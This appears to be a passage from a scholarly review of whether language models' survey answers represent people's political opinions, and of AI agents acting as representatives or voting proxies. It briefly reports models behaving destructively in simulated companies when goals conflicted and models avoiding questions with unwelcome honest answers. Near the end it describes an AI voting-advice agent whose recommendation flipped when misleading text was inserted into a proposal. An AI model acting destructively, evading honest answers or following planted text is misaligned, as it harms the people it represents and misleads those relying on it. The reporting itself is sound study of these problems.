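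The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its choices in dilemmas depended heavily on whether it could answer "it depends" or "equal preference". When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could abstain on the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because the weak preferences had dropped out. When models could abstain in both, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices remained to rank. A reported gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices may therefore partly reflect which answers were allowed. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it consistently made the match worse for Claude models.

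Choices in written dilemmas are hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. By the paper's rating, a model would choose an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. A survey of political opinions would not reveal this tendency, which could matter a good deal when a model has to tell Ruth that a tariff may cost her money.

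A model's consistent answers may not affect its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven recent models to choose between outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit it. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary of the rest of the study, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect. A model might consistently rank one policy above another, yet try no harder when that policy is at stake.

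Other studies find different gaps between models' answers and their behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that different models state almost identical values, much more alike than people's, yet often act against them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their decisions in the final round of economic games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model secured for itself, while errors about its partner's payoff varied with the game and the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously. In simulated companies, some models that scored well on tests of moral judgement behaved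 destructively when their goals conflicted.

This half of the evidence is more worrying if an AI is going to represent someone. Randomising the order of the options and allowing a neutral answer are easy fixes to a questionnaire, but they would not show how a model will bargain over a budget on Ruth's behalf.

### When a changed answer is not a mistake

One reply to these critics is that they expect the wrong kind of consistency. *Repertoires, Not Scores* (2026) points out that many sociologists now think of culture as a repertoire of responses that people know when to use, rather than a set of fixed values. For example, someone may make a request bluntly to a brother and indirectly to an employer. On this view, a model that answered identically in every setting would be culturally incompetent, and training it to match national averages might remove variation that it ought to keep.

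The difficulty is to tell such adaptation from noise. The paper proposes a ratio, which it calls *persistence*:

persistence = (shift between contexts that matter) / (shift between presentations that don't).

Suppose the probability that a model says tariffs should go up rises by 0.30 when the prompt mentions that a town's main employer competes with imports, and by 0.05 when someone reverses the order of the answer options. The model's persistence, the ratio of the first shift to the second, is 6, and it seems to be responding to the situation. If both shifts are 0.30, the ratio is 1, and we have no reason to credit the model with more than sensitivity to prompts. The paper adds a second test of whether the model's answers in each context are distributed like people's answers in that context. This test would require polls that ask people the same question in several contexts, which ordinary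 opinion polls seldom do.

This reply answers only some of the criticisms. A person might reasonably judge a cover letter differently as a hiring manager and as a career coach, so Khan and colleagues may have been too quick to count such changes as faults. "It depends" may also be the right answer when the choice is between truthfulness and privacy without any context. But no theory of repertoires explains why an option should gain support when it is labelled A, because the letter has no cultural meaning.

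Another reply is that models have improved. The 43 models in the census study are old, and those that Libovický tested are small. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave over thirty models survey questions translated by humans into eight European languages, and varied the order and labels of the answer options. Larger models with instruction training were more consistent overall. On some questions, every model gave the same answer however the question was asked. On others, the answers were split, and some depended on the language.

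Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models made more coherent choices. They counted how often a model's choices were circular, preferring one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Circular choices became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models). Excluding the models that strongly favoured one position on the page weakened this trend only a little overall, but for occupational tasks it reduced the correlation to a statistically insignificant −0.25.

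However, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* reports that even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave personality scores with standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, and that letting a model reason first could increase the variation. Personality questionnaires and choices between tasks are different from opinion polls, so neither result establishes how stable the newest models' answers are on a question like tariffs. It makes sense to measure stability for each question and to report the score together with how much it changes when the question is presented differently.

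Suppose a model passed all of these tests. It gives the same answer about tariffs in every order and every language, its opinions fit together as people's do, and it acts on them when dividing a budget. Its opinion match with Republicans would then be a fact about the model rather than the questionnaire. But the human side of the comparison would still be what some Republicans told a pollster on one occasion, in response to one wording. Ruth, too, might have answered differently if the pollster had worded the question another way, and testing the model would not show whether she would have.

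## How well do survey answers record what people want?

If the pollster had asked Ruth the same question about tariffs again six months later, she might well have given a different answer, even if nothing about tariffs or her job had changed. Political scientists have known for at least 75 years that people's answers change like this, and they still disagree about why.

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. People might simply have changed their minds. But if opinions drift, an interview from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago, and Converse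 found that the two predicted it equally well. That is what one would expect if some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random each time. If the share with a fixed opinion is s, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2,

so 13 in 20 implies that s is only 0.3. This model fitted the answers almost perfectly on one rather abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and somewhat less well on the others. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on long-running controversies. Answers of this kind became known as *non-attitudes*.

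Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found similar instability over a shorter period. In two interviews six months apart, 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to questions about relations with Russia and about government services, when about 30% could have done so by chance. But Zaller and Feldman thought most people whose answers changed had conflicting opinions rather than none. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed at length about whether the government should guarantee incomes. Sartori could not decide. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats".

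Zaller and Feldman call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a *consideration*. On their account, most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and people answer from those few. Suppose 60% of the considerations that occur to Ruth favour higher tariffs (her employer's foreign competitors, the town's factories) and 40% count against them (prices in the shops). If she is asked twice and answers each time from whichever consideration comes to mind first, the chance that she gives the same answer both times is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Tossing a coin would give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.5, so her answers would be hard to tell apart from coin tosses, although she has thought about tariffs and leans towards raising them.

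In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), interviewers asked 457 Americans about living standards, aid to black Americans and government services, and asked 360 of them again about a month later. Half of the respondents had to say what came to mind before they answered. They made about four relevant comments per issue, and even the least informed generally made one or two, which suggests that most people do have thoughts on such matters. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides. It is harder to tell how much they cared about those reasons. Zaller later wrote that he still considered the sampling model sound, but thought the book built on it had understated opinions that citizens may be unable to put into words when a survey prompts them.

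### What the questionnaire adds

If people answer from whatever is on their minds, earlier questions in a survey can change their answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Among those who were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, 73% were willing, presumably because the earlier question made them think about fairness.

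The name of a policy can also affect survey answers. Bartels (2003), in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, cites a survey about the US estate tax, a tax on the money people leave when they die. The pollsters asked a random half of the sample whether they favoured eliminating "a federal estate tax", and 54% did. The other half heard that some people call it the death tax, and 60% favoured eliminating it. Changing the policy made a much bigger difference than changing the name, as just 26% still wanted to eliminate the tax when the pollsters asked about one that applied only to estates worth $25 million or more. A model that answered the first question exactly as the public did would have matched a majority for repeal that disappears once people can choose to tax only the very rich.

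Polls can also create opinions when they don't let people say they have none. In a 2002 survey that Bartels analysed, more than 40% of respondents said they hadn't thought about whether they favoured the previous year's large tax cut. Bartels's *Are Americans Egalitarians?* reports about the same share in 2004. The 2002 survey's question about repealing the estate tax didn't offer that reply, and about 95% of respondents took a side. Some of them had probably never thought about the repeal, but their answers look the same as everyone else's.

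### Is the noise in the question or in the person?

According to Zaller and Feldman, Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people have stable attitudes but their answers vary because survey questions are vague and people struggle to fit their attitudes to them. On this view, each answer is a true attitude plus an error. If the errors differ from one question to the next, averaging the answers to several questions on a subject should cancel out most of the error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) and found much steadier attitudes than single questions suggest.

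The improvement can be large. Let r be the correlation between people's answers to one question on two occasions. If k questions all measure the same unchanging attitude and their errors are independent, the correlation between the averages on the two occasions is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.4, which would look like very unstable opinion, ten questions give 4 / 4.6 ≈ 0.87.

Averaging a person's answers to several questions is a good reply to the claim that most people have no real opinions. It is less effective against Zaller and Feldman, because averaging ten samples of a person's considerations would also give a steadier result than using one. Averaging also changes what the survey measures. Ten questions about trade would show Ruth's general outlook on trade, while a consultation may be about one tariff on one product. Ahn, Mao and Lee's work on predicting individuals suggests that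 this difference matters, since most of what was stable and distinctive about a person's answers was specific to the question.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither side has found the main cause. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between, which left little time for opinions to change. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Rewriting four questions from a major election survey to follow best practice made no significant difference, and neither did showing the same reminder before the question both times. Most of their questions asked people to choose between candidates or policies described by lists of features, which may be less familiar than a question about tariffs. However, they report similar instability for many other kinds of questions.

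Jenke and King also tested whether people answer randomly even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for A or B for four offices. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% split their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half the participants chose partly at random. Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in people that no questionnaire can remove. Their evidence that better wording doesn't help is fairly convincing. Their case against the idea that answers vary because different considerations come to mind is weaker, because this could happen even after the same reminder, and they allow that it may be one source of the randomness.

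### What noisy answers do to an opinion match

Suppose everyone has a preferred option on a two-option question and chooses it with probability p each time. The chance that a person's answers differ on two occasions is 2p(1 − p), which equals 23% when p is about 0.87. People are unlikely to be this uniform, but the figure helps estimate how such noise would affect the scores.

Random error in survey answers makes groups look more evenly divided than they are. If 80% of a group prefer higher tariffs, but 13% of the people on each side give the opposite answer to the one they prefer, a poll will find 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.13 ≈ 72% in favour. The more randomly a group's members answer, the closer the result will be to an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models answering at random seem to match evenly split groups best. A group could therefore appear well represented partly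 because its members have given the subject little thought.

Noise also affects scores for individuals. With p at 0.87, people repeat their own answers 77% of the time, but a model that knew everyone's preferred option would match their answers 87% of the time. Park and colleagues got their 85% by dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. This treats that consistency as a perfect score, although a model could in principle exceed it.

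OpinionQA averages its scores over many questions, but this does not cancel errors the way averaging answers does. Suppose half the public favours a policy, one wording raises the measured share by six points, and another lowers it by six. The average of the two polls is correct, but a model that gives exactly 50% both times scores 0.94 on each question and 0.94 overall, because the score counts a gap in either direction as an error. It would be better to average people's answers to several questions on a subject, do the same for the model, and then compare the averages. We would learn less about any one policy, and the result would still be wrong if all the questions leaned the same way.

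### Estimating what an informed public would answer

Some stated opinions are perfectly stable but rest on ignorance. In a deliberative poll, researchers give people information and see what they then think. Bartels and another political scientist, Scott Althaus, instead estimated informed opinion from ordinary surveys. In its simplest form, the method gives each respondent an information score from 0 to 1 and fits an equation such as

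support = a + b × information + c × party + d × income.

The researcher then sets everyone's information to 1, keeps their other traits the same, and calculates the average support the equation predicts. When Althaus simulated informed opinion on a range of policies, the actual public was more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others.

The method assumes that poorly informed people, if they learned more, would answer as well-informed people with the same recorded traits already do. It doesn't test this by comparing people's answers before and after they learn more, and people who follow politics closely may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't record. The equation above also assumes that b is the same for everyone, meaning that information moves Democrats and Republicans in the same direction and by the same amount. That assumption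 became central to a dispute about the tax cut President George W. Bush signed in 2001.

The tax cut was expected to cost the US Treasury more than $1.3 trillion by 2010. Bartels cites an estimate that it would give the richest 1% of households an average of $342,472 each over ten years, and the bottom 60% an average of $3,251. Most Americans who had noticed that inequality had grown and had a view on it thought it was bad, but about two-thirds of those with an opinion on the tax cut supported it. Bartels found something similar for the estate tax. Only the wealthiest 1% or 2% of taxpayers would ever pay it, but 66% of people with family incomes under $50,000 wanted to repeal it. People's views on repeal depended more than twice as much on whether they thought their own taxes were too high as on whether they thought rich people's taxes were too high.

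Bartels (2005) reported that better-informed people were much less favourable to the 2001 tax cut. If information caused that difference, Bartels wrote, the strong support for the cut was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same survey, in which interviewers had rated how well informed each person seemed. They calculated the share of people with an opinion who supported the cut at each level of information:

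| | Very low to average | Fairly high | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Democrats | 54% | 39% | 35% |
| Republicans | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| Liberals | 51% | 41% | 37% |
| Conservatives | 82% | 85% | 88% |

Lupia and colleagues fitted separate equations for the two parties and found that better-informed Democrats were less likely to support the cut, with a coefficient on information of −1.57. Better-informed Republicans were, if anything, more likely to support it, but their coefficient of 0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bartels's single equation for everyone had given −0.91.

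If support within each party matched that of its best-informed members in the table, support among the two parties combined would fall from 69% to 67%. This rough simulation leaves out the statistical corrections that both teams used, but it shows how much the result depends on letting information affect the parties differently. Farrell (2005), in *Tax politics*, noted at the time that on the estate tax, even Bartels's own data showed a more complicated effect of information.

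Lupia and colleagues are right that "entirely" is too strong. Ignorance may still explain part of the support, since well-informed Democrats were much less supportive than the rest of their party. The high support among well-informed Republicans also doesn't prove that they had weighed the policy carefully, because they may just have known their party's position better. The survey can't settle this because interviewers recorded their impressions of how informed people were and did not test what people knew about the tax cut.

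It is even harder to show that people's opinions ran against their interests. The bottom 60% of households were due to gain about $325 a year on average, so many supporters would have gained something, at least before any service cuts or later tax rises to pay for the tax cut. Lupia and colleagues point out that someone can think inequality is bad and still accept a pay rise that increases it. That person might not see the connection, might care more about the money, or might never have cared much about inequality, and would give the same survey answers in each case. To show that supporters were mistaken about their interests, a researcher would need evidence that an opinion poll doesn't provide about how the tax cut affected their households over the years and what they would knowingly have given up for other things they valued.

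### Wants that come with conditions

Even someone who is well informed and consistent may want something that the answer options can't express. Polls collect what *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls "readily-available opinions" on a fixed set of prompts, and people seldom think in multiple-choice form. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses 1,500 short texts in which English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI model should behave.

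Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted the model to state unpopular views. About 15% mentioned whether a model should seem human, and 57% of those people wanted it to, while 33% did not. Many people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and on request. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

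AI companies often train models on *binary comparisons*, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. Suppose someone who wants plain replies by default, but chatty ones on request, sees one of each and picks the plain one. Someone who never wants a chatty reply would make the same choice, so the comparison can't distinguish a default from a ban. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons can't capture such distinctions. That is true of a single comparison, but with deliberate effort a developer could recover some of them by also collecting choices on prompts that ask for a chatty reply, though the choices still wouldn't record anyone's reasons.

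Open questions also have weaknesses. The instructions invited people to say how the model should adapt to different contexts, which probably led more of them to state conditions. The answers averaged about 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind". The 51% who did not ask for truthfulness presumably still don't want to be lied to. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers by value agreed only moderately.

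Ruth's opinion on tariffs could easily have conditions too. If her firm imports its hinges and plywood, she might want higher tariffs on finished cabinets but none on the parts. The pollster offered only "up", "down" or "the same", so an AI representative that knew just her answer, "up", might argue for a tariff on plywood.

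## What does it take to represent someone?

A journalist could interview Ruth about tariffs and learn exactly what she wants, including that she would exempt plywood, but still not be her representative. To explain what is missing, political theorists commonly start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin studied how people ordinarily use the word "representation" and found several senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. The table applies each sense to Ruth's member of Congress and adds what an opinion match would show about it.

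| Sense | The member represents Ruth in this sense if | What an opinion match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | the member won the seat by a proper process | Nothing |
| Accountability | voters can demand explanations from the member, or remove them | Nothing |
| Symbolic | Ruth and her neighbours accept the member as standing for them | Nothing |
| Descriptive | the member resembles them | Some resemblance, in survey answers |
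| Substantive | the member acts in their interests and responds to them | Nothing about actions, and something about what people say they want |

Authorisation and accountability concern how someone becomes a representative and answers to the people represented, but they set no standard for the work itself. A member of Congress who won fairly and then missed every vote would still have authority to sit there. An opinion match is direct evidence only of descriptive representation, and it covers just one kind of resemblance. A model that answers like a Republican bookkeeper in Michigan doesn't share the bookkeeper's job, town or tax bill.

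### Why interests and wishes both matter

Pitkin defined substantive representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", so neither serving people's interests nor being responsive to them is enough on its own.

Representing someone takes more than imitating what they would do. Pitkin gives the example of Jones, who is bad with figures and sends someone else to a financial conference. Jones would have panicked at the numbers and probably made the wrong decision, but it is surely not his representative's job to do the same.

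Representing someone takes more than looking after their interests. A vet acts in a dog's interests without representing the dog. Pitkin thought that we represent people whom we regard as capable of action and judgement, so they must in some sense act through the representative. They needn't give instructions, but their wishes must be at least "potentially there and potentially relevant", and what the representative does should not be in serious, lasting conflict with those wishes. This leaves plenty of room for the old dispute about whether representatives should be delegates or trustees, but it excludes the extremes. According to Pitkin's article *Political Representation*, a representative should be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out orders.

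Responsiveness therefore depends on what would happen if the person's wishes changed. Suppose two models each matched Ruth's answers on 45 of 50 survey questions in January. By June, Ruth has changed her mind on ten of those 45. One model gets this information and changes its answers to match, while the other keeps its January answers and now matches only 35 of hers. The two models had the same score in January, although only one was responsive to her.

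Pitkin's definition leaves open what an interest is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theorists have not agreed on a measurable account of interests, so political scientists have often studied expressed preferences instead. That choice is understandable because researchers need data, but their results therefore bear mainly on the second half of the definition.

### What likeness is good for

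Advocates of descriptive representation used to compare a legislature to a map. Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence in 1789 that a representative body should keep the proportions of the nation, as a map keeps those of the land. Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, suggests that this picture appeals to engineers because they often build smaller, imperfect copies of complicated things and then try to reduce the errors. Pitkin observed that, on the descriptive view, being a good representative "means giving accurate information". A map can give information about a country, but it has no authority to commit the country to a treaty, and the inhabitants can't hold it to account.

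Farrell criticises the randomly selected assembly of citizens, a popular proposal for making decisions about AI more democratic. OpenAI, for example, once sought proposals for such processes while reserving the right to ignore their conclusions. The public hasn't authorised the assembly's members to speak for it, and the assembly may have disbanded before anyone can complain. The argument applies more strongly to an opinion match, because the members of an assembly are at least citizens themselves, who can learn, change their minds and object to what others do with their conclusions.

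Some theorists think Pitkin undervalued likeness. Anne Phillips argued that people from historically excluded groups benefit from seeing members of their group in office, and that such representatives raise interests that others overlook. For example, a legislator who has raised children alone may notice that a bill on working hours ignores childcare, even though nobody asked about it. If this second benefit carried over to models, it would be an important reason to want them to resemble the people they represent. But matching someone's survey answers can't show that a model would notice what pollsters missed, because the surveys include only questions that pollsters thought to ask.

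Jane Mansbridge's "selection model" of representation offers a better defence of opinion match. Voters can't watch a politician constantly, so they may do better to choose one who already wants what they want than to rely on punishing bad behaviour afterwards. Ruth could likewise compare several models and pick the one whose answers are closest to hers. But the selection model works only if the representative has their own reasons to pursue the shared aims. There is only poor evidence that language models have such reasons. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' consistent preferences did not reliably motivate them to work better. Mansbridge also keeps a form of accountability, in which representatives explain their decisions and, ideally, they and their voters question each other to check whether they still agree.

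A model can also become a representative without anyone authorising it. Wendy Salkin argues that a person becomes an *informal representative* when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, for example by relying on their word about what its members want. A newspaper that asked a model what Republicans think of tariffs, and printed the reply as their view, would be treating the model this way. Salkin holds that an audience should do this only if it has good reason to think that the speaker has the necessary knowledge, is willing to speak for the group, and has or would have the group's authorisation. There must also be no other standing presumption against it. A carefully measured opinion match could help meet the knowledge requirement, but it has no bearing on whether Republicans would authorise the model.

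### Representatives who shape opinions

*Constructivists* think that representatives help to create the wishes and identities they claim to represent, so Ruth's wishes may not all exist before someone represents them. For Michael Saward, representation begins when someone claims to represent others and an audience accepts or rejects that claim. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, gives the example of a party for the elderly, which portrays older people as a constituency with distinct interests and itself as acting for them. If older voters come to see themselves that way, the party has helped to form the group it represents. Lisa Disch pointed out that if politicians shape what voters want, voters' preferences are not an independent standard for judging politicians.

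An AI representative can shape someone's opinions while asking about them. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the hypothetical example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, because each question brings different considerations to mind. In either case, the agent can then accurately report what the parent told it.

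Repeated conversations could improve the match between a person's opinions and a model's without the model learning anything. Suppose Ruth rates her support for a policy at 40 out of 100, the model's position is 70, and each conversation closes a fifth of the remaining gap by changing Ruth's view. After five conversations, she is at about 60 and the model is still at 70, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to about 10.

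Critics have called constructivism a "normative dead end". They argue that if representatives produce people's preferences, there is little reason to respond to those preferences. Disch replies that we should examine the conditions in which people form their preferences, including who gets to make claims about those people and what chances they have to answer back.

Fossen gives a different reply, which distinguishes two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents a client, which is a relation between two people. The lawyer may also represent the client *as* an innocent bystander, which adds a third element, the description. The client exists before the description and can reject it, so a representative may influence how people see themselves and still have a duty to respond to them.

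The distinction also helps clarify the language of AI research. A model that gives "increase tariffs" a probability of 0.28 when steered towards Republicans portrays them as a group in which 28% want an increase. An opinion match tests how accurate this portrayal is, and it can be very accurate even if the model doesn't act for any Republican as a lawyer acts for a client.

Fossen's reply seems right, but constructivism still makes agreement harder to interpret. Researchers would need to know Ruth's opinion from before her first conversation with a model, and ideally compare her with similar people who never used it, to tell whether the model reflects her opinion or shapes it.

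### Reaching the same outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing an AI representative by asking whether the group would reach an equivalent outcome if the agent took the place of the person it represents.

One could instead ask whether the agent says what the person would have said. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict in one way, because two people can make the same point in different words without affecting the decision. In another way it is too weak, because small departures can add up as a discussion goes on. So they compare where discussions end. In slightly simplified form, their measure is

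gap = the largest value of | V(person) − V(agent) |,

where V is the expected value of the outcome to the participants, first with the person taking part and then with the agent. The largest value is over a set of procedures for reaching a decision and a set of ways of valuing the outcome. A smaller gap means better representation.

It matters that the measure considers more than one procedure. Suppose Ruth and four others decide on a tariff by majority vote, and her agent always votes the opposite of how she would. The agent changes the result only if the other four split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, this happens in 6 of 16 cases, so the agent leaves the outcome unchanged 62.5% of the time. If Ruth's vote alone decided the tariff, the agent would change the outcome every time.

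Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned a small model and a larger one to write the criticisms, then tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared a severe one would drive the rich abroad. Before fine-tuning, the larger model's criticism was about whether the tax was needed, but after fine-tuning it was much the same as the participant's.

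When criticisms written by the fine-tuned models replaced one person's, or everyone's, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas criticisms from untuned models lowered it significantly. On a second measure, based on another model's judgement, replacing one person's criticism made little difference whichever model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying criticisms. As with voting, an agent can look adequate when the procedure gives it little influence.

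The results show that fine-tuning can make an agent a better substitute at one step of one procedure. The participants still wrote their own opinions, and a model estimated how much they would agree with the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be stronger evidence. They intend the agents for simulating decisions and don't advocate replacing accountable humans with them.

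Jones's case shows a more basic problem. An agent that passed the test perfectly would make the same bad decision as Jones at the conference, and it would pass even if he had never heard of the agent. The test measures how well an agent can substitute for someone, which is useful to know, but it doesn't check whether the agent serves the person's interests or has their permission.

### Habermolt in practice

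Habermolt comes closer to Pitkin's definition because its users set up their agents and can correct them. It works in four steps:

1. *Interview.* The agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory.
2. *Opinion.* On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions, joins those it thinks it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
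3. *Ranking.* Agents may propose statements as common ground, and every agent ranks them all. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, picks the winner.
4. *Revision.* The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement the agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the user something the agent did that may have misrepresented them.

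Users therefore authorise their agents, but quite broadly, since they may not know which discussions the agents have joined. They receive an account of what an agent has done by email, and revision gives them some control over it.

Low and colleagues examined how well this worked by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same direction when a program converts them into lists of numbers. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions written from memory may reflect the model's own tendencies instead of knowledge of the user. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The researchers classed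 nearly all of those agents' memories as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or two or three sentences.

These figures show that opinions written from memory were more alike, not that they were wrong. If users really agreed with one another, faithful opinions would be similar too, and if two agents swapped their users' opinions, the average similarity would stay the same. The greater variety after interviews isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy either. Users who sat through an interview may have held more distinctive views, though Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap. The interviews may also have pushed people in different directions, as in the example of the parent. A more direct test would compare what agents wrote with opinions their users had written beforehand.

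Revision was rare. Of the 91 users whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. If m is the share of users whose agent misrepresented them, and c is the share of those users who corrected it, then

m × c = 8/91 ≈ 0.09.

Habermolt could have misrepresented 9% of its users if everyone it misrepresented made a correction, or 90% if only one in ten did. Both figures assume that every revision was a correction. Some of the eight users who made revisions may have changed their minds instead, and the platform can't distinguish between the two.

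The figure does show that few users exercised the control that was supposed to make their agents accountable. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check an agent when little depends on the outcome, so more users might check on a platform that made real decisions. But correcting an agent's memory affects only what it does next. Users have to find and fix its earlier contributions themselves, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Low and Duys write that if users never come back, the agent stops representing them and reflects the company that built the underlying model.

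Low and colleagues had two models judge, from each user's memory and opinion, whether that user would prefer the winning statement to one written by a single model. The first judge chose the winner 62% of the time and the second 93%, but both rated the winners as too vague to act on, at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. When a single model was instructed to be specific, its statements scored higher, at 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about whether users would like them. The first chose them 26% of the time and the second 87%. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both widely acceptable and specific. That is plausible, but the judges differ so much that their choices are weak evidence of what the users would have said.

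### Should an AI cast someone's vote?

Habermolt's statements aren't binding, but Schneier and Sanders, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), consider agents that would vote. They argue that too little information passes between citizens and politicians. An election campaign covers a few issues, and the winner has to guess what voters think about the rest. Ballot measures are more precise, but they usually offer only yes or no, and a popular idea can fail because of its wording. An AI proxy with Ruth's views to draw on could answer hundreds of detailed questions, check with her when her view was unclear, and support a tariff on cabinets while opposing one on plywood. Proxies might also give more say to people who seldom vote, or whose preferred candidates always lose in their district.

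Schneier and Sanders concede that all this involves a lot of "ifs" and "coulds". A proxy might misunderstand its user, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To address misunderstandings, they propose that the proxy guess the user's answer to a new question and then check with the user, so that both learn how far to trust it. Their deeper worry is that people, who form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, may lose the ability to debate if proxies do it for them.

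Critics also object that predicting someone's views doesn't authorize an agent to act for them. Low and Duys accept that an agent can know a person's preferences and still be far from "holding a mandate to act for them", and that predicting how people would vote does little to make a decision legitimate or to share out power. They answer that in many decisions the alternative is to have no voice at all, as when a tenants' committee approves a rent increase without hearing from most of the tenants. This is a good argument for letting agents submit views for people to consider, but a weaker one for letting them cast binding votes in elections, because citizens who don't vote already have the right to, and others can help them use it.

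Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that people form their preferences in families, associations and movements, and that democracy depends on groups that bargain repeatedly and expect to meet again. They reject the assumption behind many such proposals that the task of politics is to efficiently collect and combine opinions citizens already have. In one of their examples, doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued for ten years about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, and the argument changed what they considered acceptable. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most could accept it. Proxies that had learned the participants' opinions in the first year could have voted immediately, but they would have voted on opinions the participants had not yet reconsidered. The objection is weaker where people would not have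 had such an argument anyway, as with most items on a long ballot.

A proxy must also resist attempts to influence it. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes building an agent to advise on shareholder votes. On a deliberately hard proposal about human rights and Microsoft's AI, the agent recommended the vote the political scientist would have cast, for the same reasons. After the political scientist inserted misleading material into the proposal, it recommended the opposite. A second agent agreed with a leading advisory firm on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to its instructions noticeably altered the rate of agreement, and new text in one proposal reversed its recommendation. Agreement on ordinary proposals was a poor guide to how the agent would respond to a proposal written to influence it. The political scientist still thinks such agents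 can give useful advice, but doesn't plan to let one vote unsupervised again soon.

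## What did political scientists learn from matching voters' answers with politicians'?

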